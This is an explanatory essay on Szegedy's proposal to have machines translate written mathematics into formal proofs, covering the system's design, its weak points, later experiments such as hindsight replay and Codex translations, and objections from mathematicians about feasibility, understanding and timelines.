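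Yang and colleagues later made the assumption explicit, arguing in 2024 that formal reasoning was "indispensable" for the next advance in AI for mathematics because proof assistants verify reasoning and give automatic feedback. In a 2025 interview with TWIML AI, Szegedy still contrasted language models' error-prone informal reasoning with reasoning that a formal system can prove correct.

This assumption was too strong. Many problems have a numerical answer, and a program can compare a machine's answer with the known one without checking the argument. This test is cruder than a proof assistant, since a wrong argument can lead to the right number, but it helped later models learn to reason in natural language. Min and colleagues, who favour formal methods, accept that by 2025 informal reasoning alone was enough for difficult competition problems.

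### What Szegedy expected to follow

Translation was expected to be useful before the machine could do research, first for checking papers and searching them by meaning. Szegedy told Qubit that the machine could eventually check the entire literature, where he said serious errors were common. In the draft, he expected superhuman problem solving to follow "very soon".

If translating and proving improve each other, there is some reason to expect a superhuman mathematician soon after machines can translate human mathematics. A machine that can formalize research papers must already be a strong prover, because it has to prove every step missing from them. But it gets the main ideas and the order in which to use them from the paper, and it would have neither for an unsolved problem. It could become excellent at proving missing steps and still be poor at finding a new approach, in which case a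 superhuman mathematician might take a long time to arrive, rather than coming "very soon".

Szegedy wrote in the draft's conclusions that autoformalization "enables" a human-level mathematical reasoning engine in the next decade. The essay *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* quotes a softer version, in which it "could enable" one over the same period. This wording apparently comes from the published paper, so the paper seems to have kept the ten-year estimate, although its abstract gives no timescale.

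Szegedy told Qubit that he ultimately wanted a machine that people could program by talking to it as they would to another person. He explains in the draft that the machine would take an ordinary description and produce a formal specification, the program and a proof that the program was correct, all at the same time. Anyone with a good idea could then build complex, safe software without hiring specialists. The machine would have to reason about programs as deeply as a person can, and he thought it would be easier to solve mathematics first.

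## How was the proposed system meant to improve itself?

The system that Szegedy outlined in 2019 would represent statements as lists of numbers called embeddings. Given a passage, it would predict the approximate embedding of the formal version rather than write that version out. It would then explore outwards from known theorems until it proved a statement whose embedding was close to the prediction. Each match would give it a new example to train on, and this training would help it find more matches. Szegedy called this a very rough outline and expected later experiments to change many of the details.

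### The direct translator

He started with a simpler design, which he called naive. As in the prime-factor example, the translator proposes several formal versions of each statement and trains on one that the prover finds to be true but not trivial. The design succeeds if it formalizes a large share of the statements after a reasonable number of attempts.

Szegedy saw at least four ways for it to fail:

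1. The first translator, which he calls the seed, is too weak to start the cycle of improvement.
2. The test for accepting translations is too loose, so the translator trains on its own mistakes and its next translations are worse.
3. The translator produces many false statements that the prover can never confirm, and progress slows and then stops.
4. The system formalizes one area of mathematics, but the next area is so different that nothing it has learned carries over.

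A stricter test lets fewer mistranslations through, but it also leaves less data to train on, and a weak translator produces little usable data to begin with.

Szegedy thought the main problem was translating text directly into formulas. A theorem may depend on an assumption made many pages earlier, and a translator that misses it produces a different theorem. An embedding, unlike a formula, can be slightly wrong and still help locate the right formula, so he proposed predicting the embedding instead and finding the formula through exploration.

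### Three models

The design uses three neural networks. In the table, a point means a list of n numbers, where n is the same for all three networks.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Formal embedding, e | A formal statement | A point |
| Approximate translator, a | An image of a page | A point, the predicted embedding of the page's formal translation |
| Exploration guide, g | A proved statement, a target point, and the embedding of another theorem that might help | A probability for each kind of reasoning step, and a score for the other theorem |

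The formal embedding has to place statements with similar meanings close together. Szegedy suggested training it on premise selection, a task DeepHOL's network already performed. The embedding needs a task of its own like this because, if e and a were trained only to agree, they could do so by mapping every statement and every page to the same point.

The approximate translator a has to predict the embedding that e would produce from a correct translation. If t(p) is a correct formalization of page p, the aim is a(p) = e(t(p)), although the system is not given t(p). A sentence often has several correct formalizations. Szegedy expected their embeddings to cluster, so the translator would only need to aim for the cluster, without choosing a wording.

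He wanted the translator to read images because mathematics relies on formulas and diagrams, and because people read the same pages. Treating each page as a single statement and using lists of one fixed length were simplifications that he expected a working system to drop.

The guide chooses among rules that he called conversions, which derive new true statements from other true statements. For example, the rule x² = x · x turns 3² = 9 into 3 · 3 = 9. Every statement the guide reaches this way is already proved. DeepHOL instead works backward from its goal.

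### One round of training

The collection of pages stays fixed, while the stock of proved theorems grows. A round of training goes like this:

1. The translator a predicts a target point for every page.
2. The guide g starts from proved theorems and applies conversions that seem likely to lead towards a target. The system keeps the new theorems and uses e to compute their embeddings.
3. When a theorem lies close enough to a target, the system checks that it is not trivial and pairs it with the page.
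4. The translator trains on the new pairs. The formal embedding trains on records of which theorems helped to produce which others. The guide trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on how close it came to a target.

The improved translator then predicts the targets again, and the next round begins.

This design answers some of the objections to direct translation. False statements can't accumulate, because conversions produce only true ones. A bad prediction for one page does little harm if other pages yield good matches. Szegedy expected exploration of an unfamiliar field to work best at the start, when the basic facts are easy to find. Those facts would give the translator its first examples from the field. If matches became scarce, the system could accept theorems further from their targets, though he warned that this might be risky in the long run.

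To handle new fields, he expected the machine to write new definitions where a paper needed them, but the outline includes no step that does this. Conversions only rearrange concepts already in the library.

### An invented example

Suppose a textbook page contains the sentence "The square of an even number is even." Suppose also that each embedding has only two numbers, so it is a point on graph paper, and that the translator predicts the point (3, 4). The guide explores and proves three theorems about whole numbers. The numbers in this example are made up.

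| Theorem | Embedding | Distance from (3, 4) | Correct translation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If n is even, then n² is even | (3.6, 4.8) | 1.0 | Yes |
| If n² is even, then n is even | (3.3, 3.6) | 0.5 | No |
| m · n = n · m | (9, 12) | 10.0 | No |

The distances are straight-line distances. For the theorem in the top row, for instance, the differences are 0.6 and 0.8, so the distance is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.

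The attempt failed because it ended at the law m · n = n · m, which is far from the target. Most attempts would fail like this, especially early on, so the guide would rarely earn a reward. To deal with this, Szegedy proposed hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method that had already worked in robotics. After a failed attempt, the system treats the place it reached as the target. Here it changes the target from (3, 4) to (9, 12). The same steps are now an example of how to reach (9, 12), and the guide can learn from them. This way, the guide can learn even from random exploration.

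The theorem "if n² is even, then n is even" is a bigger problem. It is true, its proof is not trivial, and it is the closest of the three, but it is the converse of the textbook's statement. If the system accepts the closest theorem, the translator trains on the wrong pair and its prediction moves from (3, 4) towards (3.3, 3.6). If it moves all the way, its distance from the correct theorem grows from 1.0 to about 1.24, so the translator has become worse even though the system has recorded a success.

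Other sentences could correct the mistake. "Every multiple of 4 is even" has a false converse, since 6 is even but not a multiple of 4. Exploration can never reach that converse, so the system can't match it with the sentence. With enough such examples, the translator might learn the direction of an implication. Whether the system gets better or worse therefore depends on how many of its matches are right, and Szegedy had no estimate of that.

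### Filtering the candidates

Szegedy described filtering as one of the most critical and weakest points of his proposal. The sentence that follows in the draft, "It will need a lot", breaks off there. He did suggest several filters:

- Reject a candidate that is easy to prove without the theorems that the paper points to as helpful.
- Reject one that is easy to prove equivalent to something already in the library.
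- Reject one that is very long or repeats itself, because people don't write theorems like that.
- Translate the candidate back into ordinary language and check that the result is close to the original text.

The converse in the example would probably pass the tests for triviality and length. Translated back, it might read "A number whose square is even is even", which uses nearly the same words as the textbook. The filter works only if the comparison detects the difference in logic. The test for equivalence would also throw away some correct translations, because textbooks often restate known facts.

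Translating back has outlasted the rest of the design. *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024) describes a filter of this kind for formulas that language models write directly. The filter turns each formal candidate back into ordinary language, computes embeddings of the new text and the original, and accepts the candidate if the two are similar enough. This catches some mistakes that a purely logical comparison would miss, since two formulas can be provably equivalent while only one expresses the original statement. But it still depends on the embeddings reflecting small changes in meaning.

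### Limits of forward exploration

Szegedy admitted that it is usually easier to work backwards from a theorem than to combine known facts until they produce it. His outline did not require backward search, but he found it hard to imagine an efficient system without it. He suggested using it to detect trivial variants of known theorems and to check conjectures.

A model that writes new formulas could supply the conjectures. If the formulas were close to a target and true often enough, the system could jump to them and then look for proofs, instead of exploring step by step. Szegedy doubted that enough of them would be true, and he thought it more realistic to predict an embedding and search for it. Writing formulas to match a page would also have been very close to the direct translation he wanted to avoid.

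Another difficulty was that a single network might have to be enormous to hold the skills for every field of mathematics. Szegedy proposed a market of specialized agents as one solution. The agents would bet on whether conjectures were true and earn rewards for correct predictions, formal proofs and interesting new conjectures. Rewarding interesting conjectures would bring back the interestingness problem, unless interest was judged by people or by reference to the literature.

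### Getting a first translator

The loop can't start until the translator's predictions are better than chance. Szegedy called this requirement the weakest point of the plan and suggested several ways to get an initial translator to that level.

The crudest way to embed statements is to use a dictionary. An early formal library would use fewer than a thousand defined concepts, and people could list the ordinary words for each, such as "orthogonal" and "perpendicular" for the same relation. The system could then represent a statement as a bag of words, meaning the words it contains, regardless of order. This would separate geometry from number theory, but it would give the two theorems about even squares the same embedding because they contain the same symbols.

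Szegedy also wanted to use the few hundred labelled pairs from the Kepler project. He thought these were too few to train a reasonable translator but could serve as a test or improve the dictionary. A program could make more pairs by turning formal statements into stilted but readable English. Once the system had some pairs, it could train a small network to connect separately trained embeddings of formal and informal text, with people labelling a limited number of examples.

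His most ambitious suggestion was cycle consistency, which other researchers had already used for human languages. The system trains one translator from informal to formal mathematics and another in the opposite direction. Call them F and G. For an informal statement x and a formal statement y, training pushes them towards

G(F(x)) ≈ x and F(G(y)) ≈ y.

Each translator is penalised when a statement comes back changed, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

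The two translators can also make errors that cancel out. If F always writes "odd" for "even" and G always changes it back, every statement returns intact even though every translation about even numbers is wrong. Szegedy proposed to prevent this by checking that a translation contains roughly the words the dictionary predicts. This check would catch the swap of "odd" and "even", but it would miss the error if F reversed every implication and G reversed it back. A prover would eventually expose that error, because many of the reversed statements would be false.

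Five months after the draft, a group that included Josef Urban tested methods of this kind. Wang, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration of Neural Machine Translation in Autoformalization of Mathematics in Mizar*, compared a translator trained on matching pairs with two that had none. The two without pairs learned partly by back-translation, in which a model translates a sentence into the other language and learns to recover the original. The researchers used about a million statements from the Mizar library and a program that turned them into artificial English. They counted how often a translation was identical to the correct Mizar text:

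| Test | With matching pairs | Without pairs, older model | Without pairs, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial English, 2,000 sentences | 65.2% | 26.8% | 34.1% |
| Text written by people, 131 sentences | Not tested | 0% | 0% |

The human-written text came from ProofWiki, a website of theorems and proofs. Even with three edits allowed, the best result on this text was 9.92 per cent, or 13 of the 131 sentences. Wang and colleagues also point out that a single edit, such as adding a missing "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning.

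The results on artificial English show that the models could learn something about translation without paired examples. But a program had generated that English from fixed patterns, which made it much easier to decode than a textbook. The zeros are less decisive than they look, because the models were small and took less than eight hours to train on the ProofWiki text, and because requiring identical text penalises correct translations that use different wording. Still, the zeros support Szegedy's own warning about applying methods for human languages to formal mathematics.

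*Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) later used cycle consistency to improve a translator that already worked, a small language model that writes statements in Lean. After ordinary training on examples, the model was trained with reinforcement learning, receiving a higher reward when a second translator could recover the original meaning from its Lean code. Its average cycle-consistency score rose by 0.156 on examples held back from training. Because this score was also the reward, the increase shows that the model learned to raise it, but is weaker evidence that its translations became more faithful.

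Szegedy wrote that the "critical mass" of initial matches needed to start a self-sustaining loop was highly uncertain, so he could not tell whether a dictionary and a few hundred pairs were nearly enough or far too few. His timetable depended on the answer, since most of the improvement was supposed to come from the loop once it had started.

### What changed by July 2020

OpenAI released GPT-3 between the draft and the slides that Szegedy presented on 29 July 2020. The slides end with four forward-looking ideas, in this order:

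1. Pretrain large models on all available formal and informal mathematics.
2. Use cycle consistency to train translators without matching texts.
3. Use hindsight experience replay for guided exploration.
4. Use images as the input for mathematical text.

The draft already included pretraining, which means training a model on a large amount of unlabelled material before giving it a particular task. Szegedy expected it to be important, especially at the beginning, but he listed it among possible refinements and described it mainly as a way to get better embeddings. For images, a model would predict a covered part of a formula or decide which half-page continued another. For formal statements, it would restore a missing part of a formula or predict the result of a rewrite.

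In the slides, pretraining had moved to the top of the list and become generative, so the model learns by producing text or formulas. Images, which had been the starting point of the design, had moved to last place. The list contains the main ingredients of the 2019 loop, but the slides' diagram of the overall vision is simpler. It shows a language model, a formal reasoning agent, a proof assistant, a collection of formal mathematics, and a collection of informal mathematics.

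GPT-3 is the most likely reason for the change. Szegedy included it in a table of growing models, along with Google's GShard, which had 600 billion parameters. Large-scale pretraining also offered a way around the seed problem. A model trained on enough formal and informal mathematics may learn many of the connections between them before anyone gives it example translations. Szegedy had not abandoned the older ideas, though, and the paper he published that month still cites the original work on hindsight experience replay and cycle consistency.

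### Did anyone build it?

There is no sign that anyone built the full design and published the results. In *Converting informal math language to Lean* (2021), a discussion among Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute recommended the work of Wang's group as the best published results on the subject, and the only ones he knew of. In the abstract of a May 2022 talk, *Deep Learning for Formal Reasoning*, Szegedy still called a system that could formalize and verify theories from a large collection of text a "long-term goal". He listed language models and reinforcement learning among the means of reaching this goal and did not mention exploration towards predicted embeddings.

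Researchers tested some parts of the proposed system. Two months after the draft, Lee, Szegedy and colleagues (2019), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Latent Space*, asked whether a network could follow a chain of reasoning using embeddings alone. They turned each theorem from HOList into an embedding of 1,024 numbers and trained one network to predict whether one theorem could be used to rewrite another. A second network predicted the embedding of the result without seeing the new formula. They fed each predicted embedding into the next step and compared the outcome with the results of rewriting the real formulas in HOL Light.

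After four steps, the predicted embeddings still contained useful information about which theorems could rewrite the final formula. This was encouraging because the guide has to estimate whether a series of steps is leading towards its target. But a rewrite succeeds when part of a formula has the right shape, so an embedding could score well on this test by recording shapes and symbols, yet fail to distinguish a theorem from its converse. The experiment also used no informal text.

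The evidence for hindsight experience replay is stronger. *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay* (Aygün, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) applied it to a basic prover for first-order logic that had no human proofs to learn from. The researchers treated each intermediate formula an attempt produced as if it had been the goal, and used the formulas it was derived from as examples of useful steps. An attempt that generated a thousand formulas could yield around a million training pairs, so they had to discard most of them. The new prover did as well as or better than E, one of the best conventional provers, on 16 of 20 groups of standard problems, and its proofs were shorter about 98 per cent of the time.

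Hindsight also helped a system that invents its own problems, which is closer to open-ended exploration. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), an agent makes conjectures and tries to prove them, and relabelling its failed attempts was crucial to finding ever harder conjectures that it could prove. Szegedy's design connected exploration to human mathematics by having the system aim for a point predicted from a page, which neither of these systems had to do.

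By 2022 there was less reason to try that step, because large language models had begun to translate statements directly. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, which Szegedy wrote with Wu, Jiang and others, reported this result.

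## What did sceptics object?

Szegedy's critics doubted different parts of his forecast. Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, questioned the goal, because he did not regard mathematics as a contest to prove theorems. Users of proof assistants mostly liked the goal but thought ten years far too short. Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, agreed with Szegedy that useful AI would come through formal mathematics, and doubted that language models could manage without it. By 2026, progress had been faster than the longest timetables predicted, and it had weakened the case that machines needed formal mathematics to learn to reason. It had little effect on Harris's argument, because that argument doesn't depend on how well machines perform.

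### Which humans does "human-level" mean?

In late 2021 Harris wrote a three-part series in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner, prompted by Szegedy's forecast of a "human level" reasoning engine. The first part, *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, asks whether mathematics has any single human level. Harris recalls the $100,000 Leibniz Prize, which Edward Fredkin's foundation established in 1983 for a substantial theorem in which a computer had played a major role. The theorem had to be a candidate for one of the American Mathematical Society's prizes or even a Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics. Harris points out that nearly all human mathematicians fall short of that standard.

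He supposed that Szegedy meant a machine that would equal and then defeat the Fields medallists, asking "but what else can he mean?" This was close to Szegedy's standard, which was the best people in most established domains. But it is unclear how to compare a machine with them. Mathematics has no world champion whom a machine could beat to prove its strength, as IBM's Deep Blue did in chess.

### Could a machine have thought of the Poincaré conjecture?

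Harris borrowed a harder test from his Paris colleague Jean-Michel Kantor, who doubted that AI could ever come up with the Poincaré conjecture on its own, let alone prove it. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether a closed three-dimensional space must be a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Grigori Perelman proved about a century later that it must. Kantor's challenge is to come up with the question, which Poincaré reached only after an earlier version of his conjecture turned out to be false.

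Harris imagined a machine that had read all of mathematics and every record of Poincaré's life up to 1904. In the last part of the series, he argued on computational grounds that even this machine would fail. It would have to find the right example among a vast number of randomly generated spaces, and he thought that no algorithm could always tell whether the loops in such a space shrink to a point. Harris also wondered whether the field would exist in anything like its present form without Poincaré, who came to it from differential equations, the motion of three bodies under gravity, multiple integrals and group theory.

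The computational argument did not hold up. In July 2023 Harris added notes to the essay saying that Henry Wilton, a geometric group theorist, had found mathematical errors in it and argued persuasively that computational complexity was irrelevant. The argument also assumed a random search, but mathematicians and trained neural networks don't look for examples at random. The historical argument is better, but it describes how one man reached the question and doesn't rule out other ways of reaching it.

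Both arguments count against the more ambitious vision of machines that need no mathematicians, but not against Szegedy's forecast, because he had left the choice of questions to people. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes cases in which programs formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human help. It also says that no single new result was a world-beating breakthrough, so Kantor's challenge was still open in April 2026.

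### Proving is not understanding

Harris considered another objection far more important than the one about complexity. He wrote in Silicon Reckoner that the point of mathematics is not "to become the world champion at proving theorems or formulating conjectures". He thought people do mathematics because they like it, and he agreed with the geometer William Thurston that the important things in mathematics exist in communities of people talking to each other.

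In a June 2026 essay for Boston Review, he developed this into a contrast between reasoning and understanding. He argued that AI companies value mathematics as the purest form of reasoning, while mathematicians want to know why things are true. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, which would imply that the prime numbers are, in a certain sense, distributed as randomly as possible. Computers have already confirmed it far more accurately than any commercial use requires. Mathematicians still want a proof that explains why it is true, and a million-line proof that nobody could follow would not do that. He wrote that proof checkers can guarantee that an argument is valid, but that on their own "they do not make us wiser".

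*The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) gives a small example of an opaque proof. Kontorovich needed to show that the Riemann zeta function is at least 1 in absolute value near a certain point. This was obvious to him because the library already contained a theorem that the function grows without limit there. AlphaProof, a formal prover built by DeepMind, found a long chain of steps that Lean accepted but that even an expert could barely understand. Kontorovich didn't mind, since he already knew why the claim was true and could move on to his next goal. An opaque proof can therefore be useful for routine steps, but it does not help when the opaque part is the main idea.

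Formalizing a proof can also improve people's understanding of it. Harris himself mentions Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University, who argues that formalization reveals how much "invisible mathematics" a written proof leaves out, and who uses it in her undergraduate teaching. But he was not persuaded, and in August 2026 he wrote in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!* that formalizing research is almost always "stultifying and a waste of time".

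Harris is making a claim here about what mathematics is for, so no result by a machine could refute it, even if a machine proved more than any person by the predicted date. For the same reason, his claim can't show that Szegedy's prediction was wrong.

Harris also distrusted the companies' evidence. They kept their training methods secret, and he suspected that some of the claimed autonomy depended on undisclosed work by mathematicians. Tony Feng, who has trained such models, replied that people overestimate how much of the models' mathematical ability comes from deliberate training, and that he had imparted none of his own expertise. Harris published the reply, but outsiders had no way to check it.

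### Written mathematics leaves too much out

In March 2021 duck_master (2021), in *autoformalization?*, asked on the Lean community's forum what anyone had achieved in translating whole proofs. Buzzard, who had spent that morning formalizing work by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze, replied that it was "a complete joke" to think that a computer was anywhere near understanding a modern research paper in algebraic number theory. He thought that the optimists must be reading a completely different kind of mathematics. Experts leave out a great deal, he explained, without indicating whether the gap needs a trivial calculation or a standard theorem with a very complex proof. Even doctoral students struggle with such papers.

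Another member, Roman Bars, gave the example of the word "cohomology". It can refer to at least half a dozen constructions, and authors often don't specify which one they mean.

Sceptics had a related worry about definitions. In *AI and theorem proving*, a thread that Rute (2019) had started two months before Szegedy's draft, Buzzard called making definitions an art, comparable to making new tools. Proving theorems with a given set of tools seemed much easier to him, though still very difficult for machines. The number theorist Brian Conrad liked to challenge him to make his computer discover a proof that there are infinitely many primes. Buzzard thought this would be hard even for a machine that had already been given the theorem that every whole number factors into primes in only one way.

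Jason Rute, a former mathematician who followed the field closely, agreed that machines would learn to find good definitions and interesting results very late. He knew of no system that could make its own definitions or lemmas. But he noted, as a reason to doubt his own view, that OpenAI had expected to need a new method of long-term planning to master the video game Dota, and existing methods had turned out to be enough.

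Szegedy replied that a stronger prover could fill larger gaps. This was plausible, but filling gaps can take considerable work. With the help of an AI model, Kontorovich formalized a short, one-paragraph textbook proof that √2 is irrational, and the result was 140 lines long. Mathlib already contained the theorem, so a single citation would have been enough.

He also reported that in September 2025 Gauss, a system from Szegedy's company, had formalized a strong form of the prime number theorem, though a mathematician still broke the argument down into steps. Buzzard had thought machines could not do this work of filling in what authors omit. By February 2026 autoformalization had improved. In *Autoformalization at scale*, a thread that Buran (2026) started on the Lean forum, Michael Rothgang described it as decent at proving theorems, though the proofs were still much longer.

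Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Buzzard woke to find that Lean had already checked the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. This is limited evidence against his objection, which was about machines reading long arguments, because checking a counterexample is mostly calculation. He was right about the machines of 2021. He did not say when he expected this to change, and he added that he "would love to be proved wrong".

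### There were too few matching texts

In the 2021 thread, Rute also objected that hardly any informal mathematics came paired with a formal version. The user duck_master proposed creating pairs with a program that would turn verified proofs into ordinary language, then drop words and minor lemmas to imitate looser human writing. Wang's group had already tried artificial English, but got poor results on text written by people.

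Rute thought vocabulary might be an even harder problem. He knew of no proof assistant with extensive material on calculus or probability, and nearly every research paper introduces its own terms. He suggested starting with a clean collection of textbook exercises or competition problems instead of the whole research literature.

A year later a student, Ziyu Zhou, asked in the same thread for data to train a translator of textbook exercises. Rute warned that even this would be "a big deal", since he knew of no collection that paired ordinary mathematical text with Lean. He suggested that models already trained on large amounts of general text "might be the game changer". Two months later, in May 2022, Wu, Szegedy and their colleagues published their work on using such models for translation.

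The shortage of pairs therefore mattered much less than Rute had feared, at least for translating statements. The shortage of formal vocabulary lasted longer. In September 2025 Kontorovich still could not state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, although Mathlib had grown to about two million lines. As far as he could tell, research mathematics was growing faster than the formal libraries, which would never catch up if that continued. He wanted AI translation to make the libraries grow faster than the research.

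### A checker can't detect a wrong statement

In 2021 Rute used subtraction to show how a translated statement can go wrong. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 5 = 0. The rule (n − m) + m = n then fails when n is 2 and m is 5, because the left side equals 5. A mathematician who writes the rule assumes without saying so that n is at least m, and a translator that misses this assumption produces a false statement.

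A prover can expose a mistranslated statement that is false by finding a counterexample, but not one that happens to be true, such as the Kepler conjecture with the minimum distance between centres changed from 2 to 3. Harris raised the same difficulty about a proposal that journals require a formal version of every paper, asking how anyone would know that the two versions expressed the same thing.

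In *Discussion*, Huschenbeth (2026) invited comments on a blog post in which he argued that autoformalization "lacks inherent verification and cannot be fully automated". In January 2026, Kontorovich passed on Szegedy's reply, which was that he would look for verification in the long-term success of a theory. If the definitions are right, people should be able to prove everything they want to be true, and nothing more.

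The Kepler conjecture shows how further use of a definition might reveal an error in it. Suppose the library's definition of a packing requires balls of radius 1 to have centres at least 3 apart. Sooner or later somebody will try to prove that the cannonball pyramid is a packing, and will fail, because its touching balls have centres only 2 apart. If the definition instead requires a distance of only 1, the balls can overlap, and somebody will eventually prove that a packing can fill more than 100 per cent of space.

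The method needs time and further use, so it is better suited to basic definitions than to the final theorem of a new paper, which nobody may ever build on. Huschenbeth accepted that it made the whole body of formal mathematics more robust, but he still expected mathematicians to check individual statements, especially once they did research directly in Lean and had no written original to compare them with. Kontorovich also relies on people for this. In the future he prefers, he has learned to read formal statements well enough to confirm that they mean exactly what he wants.

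### Kontorovich on language models and formal proof

Kontorovich, in *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*, set out his view of the route in 2023. He considered it "distant science fiction" that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis or develop theories beyond human comprehension, so he aimed for a useful assistant. He offered three conjectures:

1. Language models trained on natural language alone will not reason reliably at the level of professional mathematics.
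2. The path to AI that assists research mathematicians is an adversarial process, probably one in which a proof assistant tests what the model produces.
3. The main bottleneck is the supply of formal mathematics at a professional level, which has to grow by orders of magnitude.

His reason for the first was that small errors are acceptable in language but not in proofs. People would be delighted by a Bach chorale that is 98 per cent believable, but a proof that is 98 per cent correct may be worthless, because the missing part may be as hard as the original problem. For the third, he estimated that formal libraries held about 10 million pieces of training data, while leading language models needed trillions, at least 100,000 times as many. People would never write that much on their own, so machines had to help with the translation. He credited Szegedy with proposing this in 2020.

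Kontorovich added that OpenAI, Google and others were working to disprove his first conjecture, and two years later they had made good progress. In 2023, by his account, no AI system could earn a single point at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students. In 2025 several systems claimed gold-medal scores, and about half of them worked purely in natural language. Kontorovich conceded that formal verification was "not strictly necessary" for problems of that difficulty.

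The evidence from research is similar but harder to interpret. In remarks reprinted by Silicon Reckoner, Timothy Chow found it astounding that general-purpose models usually produced correct high-level proofs without training on "ground-truth feedback". His description omits the automatic checks on numerical answers that had helped models learn to reason. Kontorovich's first conjecture was about training on natural language alone, so it isn't clearly false. His claim that formal mathematics was the bottleneck looks much weaker, because the models improved greatly without first being trained on a trillion lines of it.

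By 2025 Kontorovich's objection had shifted from what AI could do to whether its results could be trusted. He calculated that if a model has a 99 per cent chance of being right at each of 1,000 independent steps, the chance that the whole argument is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. This assumes that nobody corrects any mistakes. If the model caught 99 out of every 100, the chance would rise to about 90 per cent. Kontorovich accepted that better models might overcome the problem.

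He therefore imagined a system that wrote 100 research papers a day, 99 of them correct. He still would not rely on it, because he would have to check all 100 to find the one with the error. He would rather have ten papers a year with formal proofs. Human papers contain errors too, but readers can judge an author's reliability from many signs. Those signs would not help readers tell which papers to trust if the same machine wrote them all.

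Kontorovich went too far in concluding that any error rate above zero makes a tool unusable. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician now at OpenAI, says he used ChatGPT to solve a 42-year-old problem in optimization over three evenings, catching its errors himself. But he was one expert checking one argument. For a profession receiving thousands of papers a day, the case for formal proof is strong, regardless of how the machine learned mathematics.

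Kontorovich himself proposed "quasi-autoformalization". One AI agent breaks a written proof into small steps, another translates them into Lean, a third proves them, and a fourth decides what to retry when something fails. A mathematician can intervene at any point. Szegedy wanted to minimise human involvement, but Kontorovich saw no need to, since he aimed to formalize known results much faster.

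### Ten years was too soon

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had already predicted in 1958 that computers would match people in mathematics, music, chess and psychotherapy within a decade, as Harris recalls in Boston Review. Chess alone took until 1997. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts in round numbers, though it isn't evidence about the methods of 2019.

In *Agda and machine learning*, Macmillan (2020) asked users of Agda, another proof assistant, what they thought of Szegedy's paper. He thought reactions could range from extreme optimism to dismissing it as "wishful thinking from another silicon valley technocrat". He also quoted Hales, who knew better than almost anyone how much work formalization takes. Hales found the ambitions of Szegedy's group inspiring but "would not personally bet on their time frame".

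mechvel (2020) gave the most specific answer, comparing mathematics with chess. He wrote that grandmasters consulted chess programs as authorities after about 60 years of development, but that no mathematician would ask a program whether to prove a theorem by induction or another method. He didn't think any existing prover could show that (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) for Agda's binary numbers. He expected powerful provers for algebra, able to solve harder problems than that, in about 20 to 40 years, or between 2040 and 2060.

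That was far too late, as AlphaProof was proving harder things in 2025, at least 15 years before his range began. By then mathematicians were also asking language models how to approach their problems. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had been closer in 2000, when he imagined a mathematician two or three decades later talking with a computer that suggests, among other things, trying induction.

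Rute was more hopeful about the technology, but he too doubted the date. In *CICM Machine Learning and Theorem Proving Session*, Rute (2020) found it difficult to believe that any computer would "understand" and formalize his own research within ten years, that is, by July 2030. Szegedy, who took part in the discussion, called himself "a conservative realist" and said that his expectations had only risen over the past year. In *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer*, Buzzard (2024) still treated it as an open question whether computers would one day start reasoning themselves.

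There are two figures for how many mathematicians were sceptical, and neither comes from a survey. Szegedy's impression in 2021 was that 95 per cent expected no such machine in their lifetimes. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that 80 per cent of the mathematicians in the room at a conference 18 months earlier thought that scaled-up language models could not solve open research problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. OpenAI benefits from a story about sceptics who were wrong, and the people at one meeting may not have been typical.

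The figures also concern different claims. The view Bubeck remembered was wrong, because by 2026 language models had solved some open problems, and Quanta Magazine found mathematicians using models they had earlier dismissed as too error-prone. The 95 per cent had supposedly doubted something much larger, a machine better than the best mathematicians. The fact that models have solved some open problems doesn't prove them wrong.

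Hales had changed his position by the summer of 2026, at least on what machines could do. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, he told Harris that an AI was the legitimate author of the counterexample to the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem about points in the plane. Gowers thought so too, but Harris disagreed because he believes an author must intend to be one.

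## Did machine-translated problems make provers improve themselves?

Formal provers did improve by practising on machine-translated problems, first in a small experiment in 2022 and then on a huge scale in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. Szegedy had expected the translator and the prover to improve each other, but the improvement was mostly in the prover. The translator was usually a general language model trained for other purposes, and no published system kept improving without such outside help.

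### Codex translates competition problems

Wu and colleagues, including Szegedy, tested two language models, Google's PaLM and OpenAI's Codex. They gave each model a few English problems, each followed by its translation into Isabelle's language, and then a new problem to translate. Neither model had been trained for this task. The problems came from MATH, a collection of 12,500 school competition problems. Many of these ask for an answer instead of a proof, so the researchers added the known answer to the question to make it a claim that Isabelle could express.

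One olympiad problem from 1987 is to prove that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. Codex wrote a theorem that assumes such a function exists and concludes `False`, which is a correct way to state an impossibility.

The researchers checked 150 of Codex's translations by hand and found 38 (25.3 per cent) perfect. Most of the failures came from incorrectly matching ordinary words to Isabelle's definitions. For example, Codex often failed to connect "the greatest possible value" with Isabelle's function for a maximum. When a problem mentioned a linear function, Codex used `linear` as if Isabelle already had a concept by that name. It translated that problem correctly once the prompt included a related example about a line.

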